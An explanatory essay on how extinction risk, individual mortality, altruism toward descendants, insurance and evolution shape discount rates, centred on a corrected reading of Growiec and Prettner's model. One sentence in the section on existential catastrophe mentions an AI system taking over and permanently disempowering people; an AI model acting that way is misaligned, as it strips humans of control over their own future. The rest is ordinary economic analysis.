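# Extinction Risk as a Source of Impatience: Discounting, Care for Descendants and the Case for Prioritising Survival

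## Discount rates and the chance of not surviving

Discounting means giving a future benefit less weight than the same benefit today. Economists discount when costs and benefits fall at different times, as when a government weighs the cost of a flood barrier against the damage it will prevent over the next eighty years. One simple reason to discount a future benefit is that people may not live to receive it. A person may die before a pension pays out, and a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid may end a whole society before its investments produce their benefits. Should a society that may end therefore invest less in its future than one that is sure to last?

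The theory economists use to answer this began with a society that was certain to last. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed that the community "goes on for ever" and never loses its savings to misfortune. On his illustrative figures, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. He also considered a person who lives for a fixed number of years, and noted that they would save less than someone who lives for ever. Neither case covers a community that may or may not survive. According to the economist Partha Dasgupta, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), Menahem Yaari in 1965 was the first to bring the risk of death or extinction into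 Ramsey's model.

### Utility, discount factors and discount rates

Economists use "utility" to mean well-being expressed as a number. In the standard models it depends only on consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, sometimes with an estimated price for things like clean air. As the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Discounting for climate change*, this leaves out much that affects how well a life goes, such as friendships, health and a sense of purpose. The models do include one feature of real life that matters a lot here, which is that each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before it.

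A discount factor is the weight, usually between 0 and 1, given today to one unit of utility at a later date. If a unit of utility fifty years from now counts for 0.6 of a unit now, the discount factor for that date is 0.6. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which this weight shrinks. If the rate is a constant ρ, the factor after t years is e^(−ρt). Ramsey gave the example of a rate of about 0.75% a year, which halves the weight of utility roughly every century. Small differences in the rate become large differences in weight over long periods. At 1% a year, utility keeps 37% of its weight after one century and 14% after two. At 3%, the weights are 5% and 0.25%.

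One possible reason to give later utility less weight is simply that it is later. Economists call this pure time preference, and Ramsey thought it indefensible between generations, a product of "weakness of the imagination". Uncertainty is a separate reason. Someone with no pure time preference cares as much about a headache in 2150 as about one tomorrow, but will still discount the later one if there may be nobody around to have it.

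### Discounting consumption: the Ramsey rule

Most public arguments about "the discount rate" concern money or consumption, and the rate for consumption can differ widely from the rate for utility. Ramsey explained the difference with a loan. Anyone who can lend at 5% must value £1 now and £1.05 next year equally, because they could swap one for the other, so they discount money at 5%. Their discount rate for utility may be quite different, since a pound may benefit them more or less next year, depending on how rich they are by then.

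Greaves defines the discount factor for consumption t years from now as the most consumption a society would give up today to gain one more unit then. Two things reduce this factor.

Suppose first that consumption per head grows at a rate g, say 2% a year. An extra pound does less for people once they are richer, and a number written μ measures how quickly its usefulness falls: when consumption rises by 1%, the utility of an extra pound falls by about μ per cent. With μ = 1, a person with twice the consumption gets half as much out of the pound. With μ = 2 they get a quarter as much. Growth therefore shrinks the utility of an extra pound at a rate of μg a year. In addition, society may discount utility itself, at a rate δ. The weights e^(−μgt) and e^(−δt) multiply, so their rates add:

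r = δ + μg

The Ramsey rule is r = δ + μg, where r is the discount rate on consumption, δ the discount rate on utility, g the growth rate of consumption per head, and μ the elasticity of marginal utility (other writers use η or σ). If future people will be poorer than we are, g is negative, which lowers r.

Greaves compares the values used in two well-known studies of climate policy. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review set δ at 0.1%, μ at 1 and g at 1.3%, which makes r 1.4%. William Nordhaus's 2008 study set δ at 1%, μ at 2 and g at 2%, which makes r 5%. A benefit of £100 a century from now is worth about £25 today at Stern's rate and 67 pence at Nordhaus's. Most of that gap comes from μg, which reflects assumptions about how rich our descendants will be and how much that should count, rather than from δ, where the chance of not surviving belongs.

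### How a hazard becomes a discount

The hazard rate of an event is the probability that it happens in a given year if it has not happened already. If a society has a constant hazard rate h of coming to an end, it survives each year with probability 1 − h, and so survives t years with probability (1 − h)^t. Utility t years ahead exists only if the society does, so its expected value is the utility multiplied by (1 − h)^t. This number shrinks every year, so it acts as a discount factor on future utility.

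For small hazards, (1 − h)^t is very close to e^(−ht), so a hazard of h works like a discount rate of roughly h. A hazard of 1% corresponds to a rate of 1.005%, and one of 10% to a rate of about 10.5%, but the difference is too small to matter at the hazard levels relevant to extinction.

A higher hazard lowers the discount factor and raises the discount rate, and both changes mean greater impatience. The directions are easy to confuse because people say "more discounting" or "a higher discount" without specifying which number they mean.

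| Yearly hazard | Yearly discount factor | Chance of surviving a century | Expected survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 90% | about 1,000 years |
| 0.5% | 0.995 | 61% | about 200 years |
| 1% | 0.99 | 37% | about 100 years |

The last column is roughly 1/h. The society ends in year T if it survives T years and then fails, which has probability (1 − h)^T × h. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses this expression for the date of human extinction, and averaging T over it gives very nearly 1/h. This average is a little misleading as a forecast, because at a hazard of 1% a year the society has an even chance of ending within 69 years, but the small chance of a very long run raises the mean to about 100.

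Suppose an irrigation scheme would reduce the present generation's utility by 1 unit and give people thirty years from now 1.5 units. With no risk of extinction and no other reason to discount, it would be worth building. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the expected benefit is still 1.46 units. At 1% it falls to 1.11, and at 2% to 0.82, so the society should no longer build the scheme, even though it would work just as well and people care just as much about those who would use it.

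That calculation assigns zero utility to a world without people. The choice of zero does not affect the decision about the irrigation scheme, because water is useful only if somebody is there to drink it or farm with it, and any other number would change the value of building and not building equally. The choice matters when a project changes h, because the comparison is then between people existing and not existing, and the main thing one needs to know is how much better a life is than no life.

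The hazard can also change over time. The chance of surviving to a given date is then the product of each year's chance of survival up to that date. The discount rate on utility at any date is the hazard at that date, meaning the probability of extinction then, given survival until then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states this general result for the aim of maximising the expected sum of well-being.

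A society might have pure time preference as well as face a hazard. The yearly weights multiply again, so δ is the sum of the two rates. Some writers, including Greaves, call the whole of δ the rate of pure time preference. This makes no difference in a model without risk, but once there is a hazard it gives two different things the same name. The British government separates them. The formula in HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025) has 0.5% for impatience, 1% for catastrophic and systemic risks, and 2% for growth.

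### What this does to saving

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dasgupta works through an economy simple enough to give a numerical answer to Ramsey's question. Every unit of capital yields a fixed return i each year. As long as i is above r, society gains by saving more, and as long as it is below r, society gains by saving less, so on the best path the two are equal. Putting i in place of r in the Ramsey rule gives the growth rate of consumption, g = (i − δ)/μ. Capital has to grow at the same rate, because otherwise society would either run it down to nothing or pile up more than it ever uses. Saving a share s of output makes capital grow at s × i. The best share to save is therefore

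s = (i − δ)/(μi)

With i at 5%, μ at 1.5 and no discounting of utility, the society should save 67% of its output. If δ consists only of an extinction hazard, that share falls to 65% for a hazard of 0.1% and to 53% for a hazard of 1%.

These saving rates are too crude to take literally. The model economy has only one kind of capital and no technical progress, and with μ at 1 and δ at 0.1% the formula recommends saving 98% of output, which Dasgupta calls outlandish. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because it follows from the lower weight on later generations. A society that may end should therefore put less into ordinary investment, which pays off only if people survive and does not help them survive. The size of the reduction depends on the hazard, and at 0.1% a year it is slight.

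### Extinction, existential catastrophe and individual death

Few estimates of the hazard exist, and the best-known one covers more than extinction. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an "existential catastrophe" within the next century at one in six. If the yearly hazard h is constant, then (1 − h)^100 = 5/6, which gives an h of about 0.18% and an expected survival of around 550 years.

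But an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Ord explains that the term covers either the death of the entire population or a collapse of civilisation from which there is no recovery. Growiec and Prettner mention another possibility, an AI system that takes over and permanently disempowers people without making them extinct. The distinction often gets lost. For example, the news article *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) refers to extinction in its title but discusses Ord's figure for existential catastrophe. The distinction matters for discounting because extinction leaves nobody to benefit from an investment, whereas an extra sack of grain might be worth more to people in a ruined civilisation than to us. Treating the whole 0.18% as a chance that future utility vanishes therefore overstates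 what Ord's estimate implies for the discount rate.

The number is also rough. Ord asked readers to take his estimates only as showing the right order of magnitude, a caveat quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. Nor does he treat the risks as fixed. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he reviewed how the risks from climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI had each changed since he wrote *The Precipice*.

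People also face the risk of dying individually, which for most is much larger than the risk of extinction. At a constant hazard, someone who can expect to live another fifty years has a 2% chance of dying each year. Growiec and Prettner write m for this individual mortality and M for the risk that all humans die at once. To a person who cares only about their own consumption, the same chance of either is an equally good reason to spend now, but the two risks affect a population very differently. If a million people each face an independent 2% chance of dying this year, about 20,000 will die, and the remaining 980,000 or so can have children. If they instead face a single 2% chance of all dying together, the expected number of deaths is still 20,000, but if they do die, no one is left to have children.

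## Individual death and human extinction in one model

Growiec and Prettner put individual mortality m and extinction risk M into one formula, then change whose utility the formula adds up. For someone who cares about their descendants, m can drop out of the formula, but M remains. This section follows the short derivation in full because one step contains a mistake.

### A risk of death that ignores age

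The treatment of mortality comes from the French economist Olivier Blanchard, who in 1985 was studying whether government borrowing makes people spend more. He needed a model in which people die, but with realistic lifespans he would have had to keep track of everyone's age, because people of seventy and people of twenty plan differently. He instead assumed that everyone has the same chance of dying each year, whatever their age. Economists call this the perpetual youth model.

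People discount future utility for the chance of dying, as they would for any other hazard. According to *The Blanchard (1985) Model of Perpetual Youth*, teaching notes from Johns Hopkins University, people in this model therefore behave almost exactly like immortals whose pure time preference is higher by m, the chance of dying.

The assumption is badly wrong about old people. If m is 1.2%, the average life is 83 years, but about 30% of people live past a hundred, and in a world of 8.2 billion some 47,000 are over a thousand years old. The average is also a little high. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts global life expectancy at birth at 73.3 years, which corresponds to an m of about 1.36%. These errors would matter a great deal for one person's retirement plans but matter much less for a family line, as explained below.

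Blanchard found that government borrowing does make such people spend more. If the government cuts taxes now and raises them later to service the debt, some of today's taxpayers will be dead by then, and people not yet born will pay in their place. The extra spending uses up resources that would otherwise have gone into capital. Building on work by Philippe Weil, Buiter (1986) showed in *Death, Population Growth, Productivity Growth and Debt Neutrality* that the effect disappears only if the rate at which new people arrive, which is the death rate plus the population growth rate, is zero. The effect therefore depends on new arrivals rather than on the impatience that death creates. Even immortals would spend more after the tax cut if newcomers they did not care about kept joining the population and sharing the later taxes. Growiec and Prettner's results also depend on whether people regard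 those born later as strangers or as their own.

### The selfish person

Each year in the model, people consume first and then face the risk of death. Someone alive in year 0 enjoys the utility of year t only if they have personally survived until then, which has probability (1 − m)^t, and if humanity has survived too, which has probability (1 − M)^t. Expected utility is therefore the sum over all years of

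(1 − M)^t (1 − m)^t u(c_t)

where c_t is consumption in year t and u(c_t) the utility it gives. The yearly discount factor is (1 − M)(1 − m), and the effective discount rate is very nearly M + m. Swapping m and M changes neither, which is why a selfish person has no reason to tell the two risks apart.

### When everyone knows the date

Growiec and Prettner reach this formula by first supposing that humanity will end in a known year T. A selfish person then gives year t the weight (1 − m)^t up to year T, and zero afterwards. T determines where the sum stops but does not change the weights before it. Extinction risk lowers the weight on a year only when people doubt that humanity will reach that year, and nobody doubts that humanity will reach the years before T.

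Uncertainty about T produces the discount, because year t happens only if the end comes in year t or later. At a constant hazard M, the probability of this is (1 − M)^t, which is the weight in the formula above.

Suppose a dynasty of constant size lives off a store of grain that neither grows nor rots, and its utility is the logarithm of consumption (the case μ = 1 in the Ramsey rule). If the dynasty knows that the world will last exactly 100 years, its best plan is to eat a hundredth of the original store every year. If instead the world faces a 1% risk of ending each year, it will also last 100 years on average, but the best plan is to eat 1% of whatever is left. Both plans begin with the same ration, but under the second it shrinks by 1% a year, and after fifty years it is about 60% of its original size. The dynasty facing the uncertain end eats more in early years than in later ones because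 any year may be the last.

A known end still discourages investment, though. A forest that takes fifty years to mature is worthless to people who know the world will end in forty. For a similar reason, Ramsey's person with a fixed lifespan saved less than one who lived for ever. Unlike a known date, which devalues only projects that pay off too late, a hazard lowers the value of every project that takes time to pay off.

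### Adding descendants

A dynasty in this model is a person together with all their descendants, and it values the utility of each member equally. In every year a share m of its members die, and each survivor then has b children on average. Its size changes by a factor (1 − m)(1 + b) a year, which Growiec and Prettner write as 1 + n, with n the rate of population growth. The dynasty's utility in year t is the number of members alive multiplied by the utility of each, so its yearly discount factor is

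(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) = (1 − M)(1 + n)

If births exactly replace deaths, n is zero and the factor is 1 − M. At m = 1.2%, this requires a birth rate of about 1.215%, slightly above the death rate because only survivors have children. A member who postpones consumption until next year may die before enjoying it, but then someone else in the dynasty will enjoy it, and the member values that person's utility as much as their own. Individual death therefore gives the dynasty no reason to consume sooner. Extinction kills the members and also prevents the births that would have replaced them, so the factor 1 − M remains whatever the birth rate.

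The table compares a selfish person with a dynasty when m is 1.2% and births replace deaths. For two levels of extinction risk, it gives the effective discount rate and the weight on one unit of utility 50 years ahead.

| | M = 0.1% | M = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish person: effective rate | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Selfish person: weight at 50 years | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Dynasty: effective rate | 0.1% | 1.0% |
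| Dynasty: weight at 50 years | 0.95 | 0.61 |

Both weights fall by about 36% because only (1 − M)^50 changes. Altruism affects how large each weight is before the fall, but not the proportion by which it falls.

Whether the dynasty reacts more than the selfish person to a rise in extinction risk depends on the measure. Both discount rates rise by 0.9 percentage points, but the dynasty's rises tenfold and the selfish person's by a factor of 1.7. The rise in risk can also change the dynasty's decisions without changing the selfish person's. Suppose a project requires giving up one unit of utility now for 1.5 units in fifty years. The selfish person rejects it at either level of risk, since they would need 1.92 units even at M = 0.1%. The dynasty needs 1.05 units at the lower risk and 1.65 at the higher, so it accepts the project at first and rejects it when M rises.

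If we used the United Nations' life expectancy instead of 83 years, the selfish person's weights would be 0.48 and 0.30. The dynasty's weights would not change, because m cancels out, so the unrealistic ages in Blanchard's model matter little here.

### Average or total utility

When births do not match deaths, the dynasty has to decide whether having more members makes things better. Growiec and Prettner handle this with a number θ between 0 and 1, which sets how much the size of the dynasty counts. The discount factor becomes

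(1 − M) × [(1 − m)(1 + b)]^θ

At θ = 1 the dynasty adds up everyone's utility, as in total utilitarianism, which economists call Benthamite after Jeremy Bentham. At θ = 0 it considers only the average utility of those alive in each year, which economists call Millian after John Stuart Mill. Growiec and Prettner use a similar parameter in their companion paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), where they ask what an advanced AI that cared about human welfare might maximise. There they also call the Millian case "time-indexed average utilitarianism", and they note the best-known difficulty with the Benthamite case, the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", in which the best outcome is a maximally large population whose lives are barely worth living.

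When θ is 0, the dynasty is Millian. It is indifferent to how many descendants it has but cares fully about how well the existing ones are doing, so individual mortality does not appear in its discount factor. Setting θ to 0 therefore does not make anyone selfish, and no value of θ gives the selfish person's factor of (1 − M)(1 − m) when births replace deaths. Describing someone who cares about their children, but less than about themselves, requires a separate measure of altruism.

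| Whose utility counts | Yearly discount factor | If births replace deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One selfish person | (1 − M)(1 − m) | (1 − M)(1 − m) |
| Dynasty, average utility (θ = 0) | 1 − M | 1 − M |
| Dynasty, in between | (1 − M)[(1 − m)(1 + b)]^θ | 1 − M |
| Dynasty, total utility (θ = 1) | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 1 − M |
| Everyone, under a social planner | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 1 − M |

The paper also includes a genetic case, in which only the number of copies of a person's genes counts. When the population is constant, the factor in this case lies between the selfish person's and the dynasty's.

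Economists disagreed about θ long before anyone applied it to extinction. David Cass's 1965 growth model, which became a standard reference, discounted utility per head at a plain rate of time preference even though its population was growing. Others subtract the population growth rate, n, from that rate. *Population Growth*, part of the economic theory reference site HET Website, argues that Cass's choice is fair between generations but unfair between individuals, because a person born into a large generation counts for less. Subtracting n treats individuals alike and gives larger generations more weight. The site firmly favours treating individuals alike because it finds no good reason to make the generation the basic unit.

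The choice between average and total utility can matter more than extinction risk. The United Nations projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. If M is 0.1%, the weight on utility per head sixty years from now is 0.94 when one counts average utility and 1.18 when one counts total utility. Under total utility, then, a small gain for each person in the 2080s is worth more than the same gain for each person today.

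### When the sum has no limit

That last figure is harmless over sixty years, but it becomes a problem if population growth never stops. If (1 − M)(1 + n) is 1 or more, each year counts at least as much as the year before, so the total over all future years is infinite unless utility per head shrinks towards zero. A plan that gives everyone a little more for ever also has an infinite total, so the planner cannot rank the two. Growiec and Prettner therefore require (1 − M)(1 + n) to be below 1, which roughly means that M must be larger than n.

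Past growth rates would not meet this condition at any plausible level of risk. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that the world's population was growing at over 2% a year in 1963 and at less than 1% by 2020. To keep the sum finite at the 1963 rate, M would have to exceed 2%, which would mean humanity could expect to survive for less than fifty years.

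But no population can grow like that for ever. At 1% a year, today's 8.2 billion people would become about 170 trillion within a thousand years. The United Nations estimates an 80% chance that the world's population will peak this century, and projects that it will then fall slightly, to 10.2 billion by 2100. Once growth has stopped, any positive M keeps the sum finite. The total is therefore infinite only because n is treated as a constant, which simplifies the algebra but has no demographic basis over long periods. With θ = 0 the problem does not arise, because the factor does not depend on population growth.

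### Counting everyone

The final case is a social planner who adds up the welfare of the whole population. Here Growiec and Prettner find a discount rate that changes over time and converges to the dynasty's rate only in the long run. They attribute this to extinction, arguing that if humanity ends at a finite date, the perpetual-youth assumption that people have the same outlook at every age no longer holds.

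That explanation does not fit their own formula. For a constant population, they give year t a weight proportional to

(1 − M)^t × [1 − (1 − m)^(t+1)]

The term containing M shrinks at a constant rate. All the variation in the discount rate therefore comes from the square bracket, which depends only on individual mortality and not on M.

The bracket also produces strange weights. With m at 1.2% and M at 0.1%, the planner gives year 1 almost twice the weight of year 0. The weights keep rising for 212 years, by which time a unit of utility per head counts 62 times as much as it does today. A planner who dislikes extinction risk has no reason to weight the future this way.

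The sum counts people more than once. Growiec and Prettner add up the lifetime utility of everyone born from year 0 onwards, but they use N_t, the entire population in year t, as the number of people born that year. If the population stays at one million, the sum contains a million people in year 0. In year 1 it contains the 988,000 who survived from year 0 plus another million "newborns", most of whom are those same survivors. The count for year 1 is therefore 1,988,000, though only a million people are alive, and it keeps climbing towards 83 million.

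The true number of births is much smaller. Survivors have b children each, so births make up a share b/(1 + b) of that year's population, or 12,000 people a year in the example. In Buiter's version of Blanchard's model, each new cohort is also a fraction of the population, equal to the death rate plus the growth rate.

Putting N_t × b/(1 + b) in place of N_t removes the double counting, but the discount rate still varies. The sum now covers only people born since year 0, and in year 0 that is 12,000 people out of a million. The other 988,000 were born earlier, and they are missing. In year t the survivors of this older group number N_0(1 − m)^t/(1 + b). Adding them to everyone born since gives exactly N_t, the number of people alive. Expected welfare is then the sum over all years of

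(1 − M)^t N_t u(c_t)

N_t grows by a factor of 1 + n each year, so the discount factor is (1 − M)(1 + n) from the first year onwards. The discount rate stays constant when extinction risk is included, and the perpetual-youth assumption still holds.

Calvo and Obstfeld (1985) had set up the planner's sum this way forty years earlier, in *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Uncertain Lifetimes*. They added the expected utility of generations not yet born to the remaining expected utility of people already alive. In their economy, which has no extinction risk, total consumption follows the ordinary Ramsey rule with a constant rate. They also found that, when people have pure time preference, a planner who discounts living people's utility to today and unborn people's utility to their birth will want to change the plan as soon as the unborn arrive. They avoid this by discounting everyone's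 utility back to their date of birth. When extinction is the only reason to discount, the problem does not arise, because the chance that a given year will never come is the same for the old and the young.

The mistake barely affects the paper's main conclusions. The long-run factor is right, and after the correction it holds from the start, so the planner and the Benthamite dynasty agree in every year. The publication list of Growiec, a professor at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, still has the paper as a 2025 preprint, although the companion paper appeared in *Economic Modelling* in 2026.

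### What the model takes as given

Growiec and Prettner assume that M stays constant forever, and the numbers above depend heavily on this. If M rises from 0.1% to 1% and stays there, the dynasty's weight at 50 years falls from 0.95 to 0.61. If M returns to 0.1% after ten years, the weight falls only to 0.87. People who hear that extinction has become more likely therefore also need to know how long the increase will last.

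Growiec and Prettner also take births as given, and the contrast between the two risks depends on how births respond to mortality. Suppose individual mortality, m, rises from 1.2% to 2.1%. If births rise enough to keep the population constant, the Benthamite dynasty's discount factor does not change. If the birth rate stays the same, the population shrinks by about 0.9% a year, and the dynasty's weight on utility 50 years ahead drops from 0.95 to 0.60, almost the same effect as raising extinction risk, M, to 1%. Their conclusion that people with descendants should react more strongly to extinction risk than to their own mortality therefore depends on population growth being fixed in advance. The Millian case does not need this condition, because m does not appear in the discount factor.

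Births also replace deaths only on average. A large dynasty will come close to the average, but a small family can die out by chance. Buiter notes that the death hazard in his model can also represent the risk that a family line ends in childlessness. Growiec and Prettner assume populations large enough to make the risk of dying out by chance negligible.

People's choices depend on what they believe m and M to be. They can base their beliefs about m on the deaths they see and the mortality tables insurers publish. But nobody has observed a human extinction, and Growiec and Prettner describe beliefs about M as speculative and subjective. Someone who believes that M is zero is not made more impatient by extinction risk, however high the true risk is.

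Someone who is unsure about M has to average the discount weights implied by its possible values, rather than put an average M into the formula. Suppose a dynasty of constant size thinks it equally likely that the true hazard is 0.1% or 1% a year. Its weight on utility 50 years ahead is the average of 0.95 and 0.61, or 0.78, which corresponds to a discount rate of 0.50% a year. At 500 years the weight is 0.31 and the rate is only 0.24%. The rate falls at longer horizons because, if humanity is still around in 500 years, the hazard was almost certainly the low one.

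## Heirs, insurance and genes: what offsets individual death but not extinction

Most people care about their children, but few care about them as much as about themselves. Their discount rate should therefore fall between the selfish person's M + m and the dynasty's M. Someone with no children can offset the risk of death by buying insurance. If natural selection shaped how impatient people are, reproduction may also have offset some of that risk without anyone planning it. All three offsets require someone to outlive the person who dies, so they don't offset the risk of extinction.

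### Heirs who count for less than oneself

Suppose everyone who dies leaves one heir, who takes over their consumption. Let a be the weight a person gives to the heir's welfare relative to their own, so that a = 0 means the person is selfish and a = 1 means they care about the heir as much as about themselves.

As before, next year's utility counts in full if humanity and the person both survive, which has probability (1 − M)(1 − m). If humanity survives but the person dies, which has probability (1 − M)m, the heir consumes instead, and the utility counts for a. The yearly discount factor is

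(1 − M)(1 − m) + (1 − M)ma = (1 − M)[1 − m(1 − a)]

For small risks, the effective discount rate is very nearly M + m(1 − a). With m at 1.2% and M at 0.1%, this is 1.3% for a = 0, 0.7% for a = ½ and 0.1% for a = 1. Greater altruism (a larger a) offsets more of the individual death risk m but none of the extinction risk M, because extinction leaves no one to inherit.

The same factor applies every year only if each heir cares about the next one. Nesje (2022), in *Cross-Dynastic Intergenerational Altruism*, traces this idea to Robert Barro's 1974 paper *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?* In Barro's model, parents care about their children's welfare, which depends partly on the grandchildren's welfare. A grandchild then counts for a × a, and so on for every later generation. In this model, unlike Blanchard's, a tax cut paid for by borrowing need not make people spend more, because parents linked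 to their children in this way save the money and leave it to them to cover the later taxes.

If people instead give every descendant the same weight, however distant, their discount rate falls over time. With a = ½ and the same risks as before, it starts at 0.7% a year and falls towards 0.1%, because once the person is almost certainly dead, each further year belongs to a descendant who counts for ½, just as the year before did. A unit of utility 50 years ahead has a weight of 0.74, close to the 0.70 it has under Barro's chain. At 200 years its weight is 0.45, compared with 0.25 under Barro's chain.

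Ekeland, Karp and Sumaila (2014), in *Equilibrium resource management with altruistic overlapping generations*, studied a related case in which people discount their own future utility at one rate and that of the unborn at another. They found that the combined rate stays constant only if the two rates are equal or if people do not care about the unborn. Otherwise, later generations will not want to carry out the present generation's preferred plan. The formula M + m(1 − a) therefore depends on how concern passes from one generation to the next, as well as on how strong it is.

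*The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting* (Eden 2024) uses Juan Carlos Cordoba's estimate that a is 0.11. He inferred it from how many children people have, on the theory that parents stop when another child would cost them as much as it is worth to them. In the formula, this gives a rate of 1.17%, so heirs would cancel only about a tenth of the effect of mortality. The estimate is only a rough guide because it depends on that theory of family size. If it is close to right, though, extinction risk makes ordinary parents only slightly more impatient than an equal risk of their own death. The large contrast that Growiec and Prettner describe applies to people whose a is near 1.

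### Insurance for people without heirs

An annuity is a contract in which a person gives savings to an insurer in return for an income for life. Suppose someone has 60 sacks of grain, which neither grow nor rot, and is equally likely to live another 40 years or another 80. Their utility each year is the logarithm of what they eat, they care about nobody else, and they discount the future only because they might die. Without an annuity, their best plan is to eat one sack a year for 40 years and then half a sack a year if they are still alive. If they die after 40 years, they leave 20 sacks uneaten.

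Suppose a million such people give their grain to an insurer. Half of them die after 40 years, and each leaves 20 sacks. Those sacks are enough to give every survivor another 20, so everyone can eat a sack a year for life. The risk of death no longer gives them a reason to eat more early on.

Yaari (1965) showed in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* that fair annuities remove mortality from the path of consumption. An annuity is fair if the insurer pays out everything it takes in. If a million people each deposit £100 at 5% interest and 1.2% of them die within the year, the fund holds £105 million for 988,000 survivors, or about £106.28 each. The survivors' return exceeds the ordinary 5% by roughly the mortality rate, m.

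In the Ramsey rule, consumption grows at (i − δ)/μ, where i is the return on saving, and for a selfish person δ is M + m. An annuity raises the return to i + m, so m cancels and consumption grows at (i − M)/μ. With i at 5%, μ at 1.5 and M at 0.1%, the annuity raises consumption growth from 2.5% to 3.3% a year. The person is still just as impatient, because an annuity pays them more for waiting but, unlike an heir, doesn't make later utility matter more to them.

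Suppose instead that all one million people will die together, after either 40 years or 80. If they die at 40, 20 million sacks are left over with nobody to eat them. If they survive past 40, nobody has died, so there is no spare grain to share out. The best plan is therefore the same as for the person with no insurance, which is to eat one sack a year for the first 40 years and half a sack a year after that. An insurer could pay people a bonus for every year that humanity survives only if someone outside humanity paid for the right to inherit everything left after extinction.

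Extinction also changes whether it helps to know the date in advance. Barro and Friedman's *On Uncertain Lifetimes* compares people with uncertain lifespans to people who learn their lifespans at birth, in a model with life insurance. In the grain example, insured people do better not knowing. If they all learned their dates before they could insure, no insurer could pool their risks. The short-lived would eat one and a half sacks a year and the long-lived three-quarters, which gives less utility on average than a sack a year for everyone. A community facing extinction has no insurance to lose, so learning the date would leave it better off on average than its cautious plan does. It could eat one and a half sacks a year if its time were short, or three-quarters if it were long, and waste nothing.

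In practice, few people turn their savings into annuities. Economists often attribute this to the wish to leave something to children, which fits the formula above. Someone who cares about their heir as much as about themselves would not count the 20 sacks they leave by dying early as a loss.

### The genetic case

Growiec and Prettner call their genetic case the "selfish gene" perspective, after Richard Dawkins's book. It gives descendants less weight because a child carries only about half of a parent's genes. The discount factor is

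(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)^α

where b is the birth rate and α, a number between 0 and 1, allows for the genes a parent does not pass on. When births replace deaths, this becomes (1 − M)(1 − m)^(1 − α), and the effective rate is very nearly M + m(1 − α). The genetic case therefore looks like the case of partial altruism, with α in place of a. At α = ½ the rate is again 0.7%.

In a constant population, births make up for the genes lost through deaths. Each child has two parents, so people have two children on average, and each child carries about half of a parent's genome. Growiec and Prettner conclude that reproduction only partly protects a genome against death, because a death removes a whole genome and a birth reproduces only about half. But the birth rate in the formula already counts each child once, not once for each parent, so discounting it for the missing half applies the same reduction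 twice.

With α at ½ and m at 1.2%, the formula implies that every genetic lineage would lose 45% of its copies in a century, which is impossible if just as many people are alive and each has a full set of genes. Apart from a small loss through mutation, the exponent should be 1, which makes the genetic case the same as the dynasty's.

A child carries only half of a parent's genes, and this does matter when the parent must choose between eating some food and giving it to the child. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), Rogers predicted that long-term real interest rates should settle at ln(2) per generation, or about 2% a year. At that rate a benefit doubles over a generation, which makes up for the child's half share. Robson and Szentes, in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection* (2008), accepted his basic method of deriving preferences from reproductive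 success but showed that the 2% does not follow. The functional form Rogers chose does not produce evolutionarily stable behaviour. His argument also needs parents and children to settle on an intermediate level of a particular kind of transfer, and in general they need not.

### Disasters that everyone shares

The more common evolutionary argument starts from the timing of births. If a person puts off having a child for a year, they may die first, and meanwhile the rest of the population grows, so the child will be a smaller part of it. Delay therefore reduces a lineage's expected share of the population each year by the mortality rate plus the population growth rate, and natural selection should favour people who discount at that combined rate. *Why wait?* (2026) gives the same rule with mortality that varies by age. Under this rule, harsher environments and faster population growth both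 favour having children younger.

This rate looks too low. Estimates from modern hunter-gatherers suggest that our ancestors' yearly risk of death ran from about 1% at age ten to 4% at age sixty, and their numbers hardly grew over two million years. Yet some studies find that people today discount at 12% to 20% a year. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, explain the gap by proposing that many ancestral risks, such as droughts and epidemics, struck everyone at once.

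Suppose each member of a large population has an equal chance of having one child or two, and that each child has a single parent. If the outcomes are independent, the average is one and a half children, and the population grows 58-fold in ten generations. If a single event, such as a good or a bad harvest, decides the outcome for everyone, the population doubles in about half the generations and stays the same size in the rest. In ten generations it typically grows only 32-fold, even though each person faces the same odds in both cases.

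Shared risk does not directly increase the disadvantage of delay, however. Robson and Samuelson proved that if a disaster cuts survival in the same proportion at every age, it slows long-run population growth but leaves the best trade-off between early and late births unchanged. The evolved discount rate equals the rate at which the population would grow if nobody died before the end of their fertile years. Shared disasters matter because they allow that rate to be high while the population as a whole does not grow.

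Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate this with birth rates based on those of the Ache, a people of Paraguay who were hunter-gatherers into the twentieth century. If people have 0.15 daughters a year between the ages of 15 and 45 and nobody dies before then, the population grows at about 5.5% a year. Ordinary deaths of 2% a year reduce this to 3.5%. A 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that only 3% of people survive reduces long-run growth to zero, because a century of growth at 3.5% multiplies the population about 33 times and a catastrophe, which happens once a century on average, undoes that growth. The evolved discount rate is still 5.5%, although each person's chance of dying in a given year is only about 3%. If those deaths were independent, a population with no long-run growth would evolve a rate of 3%.

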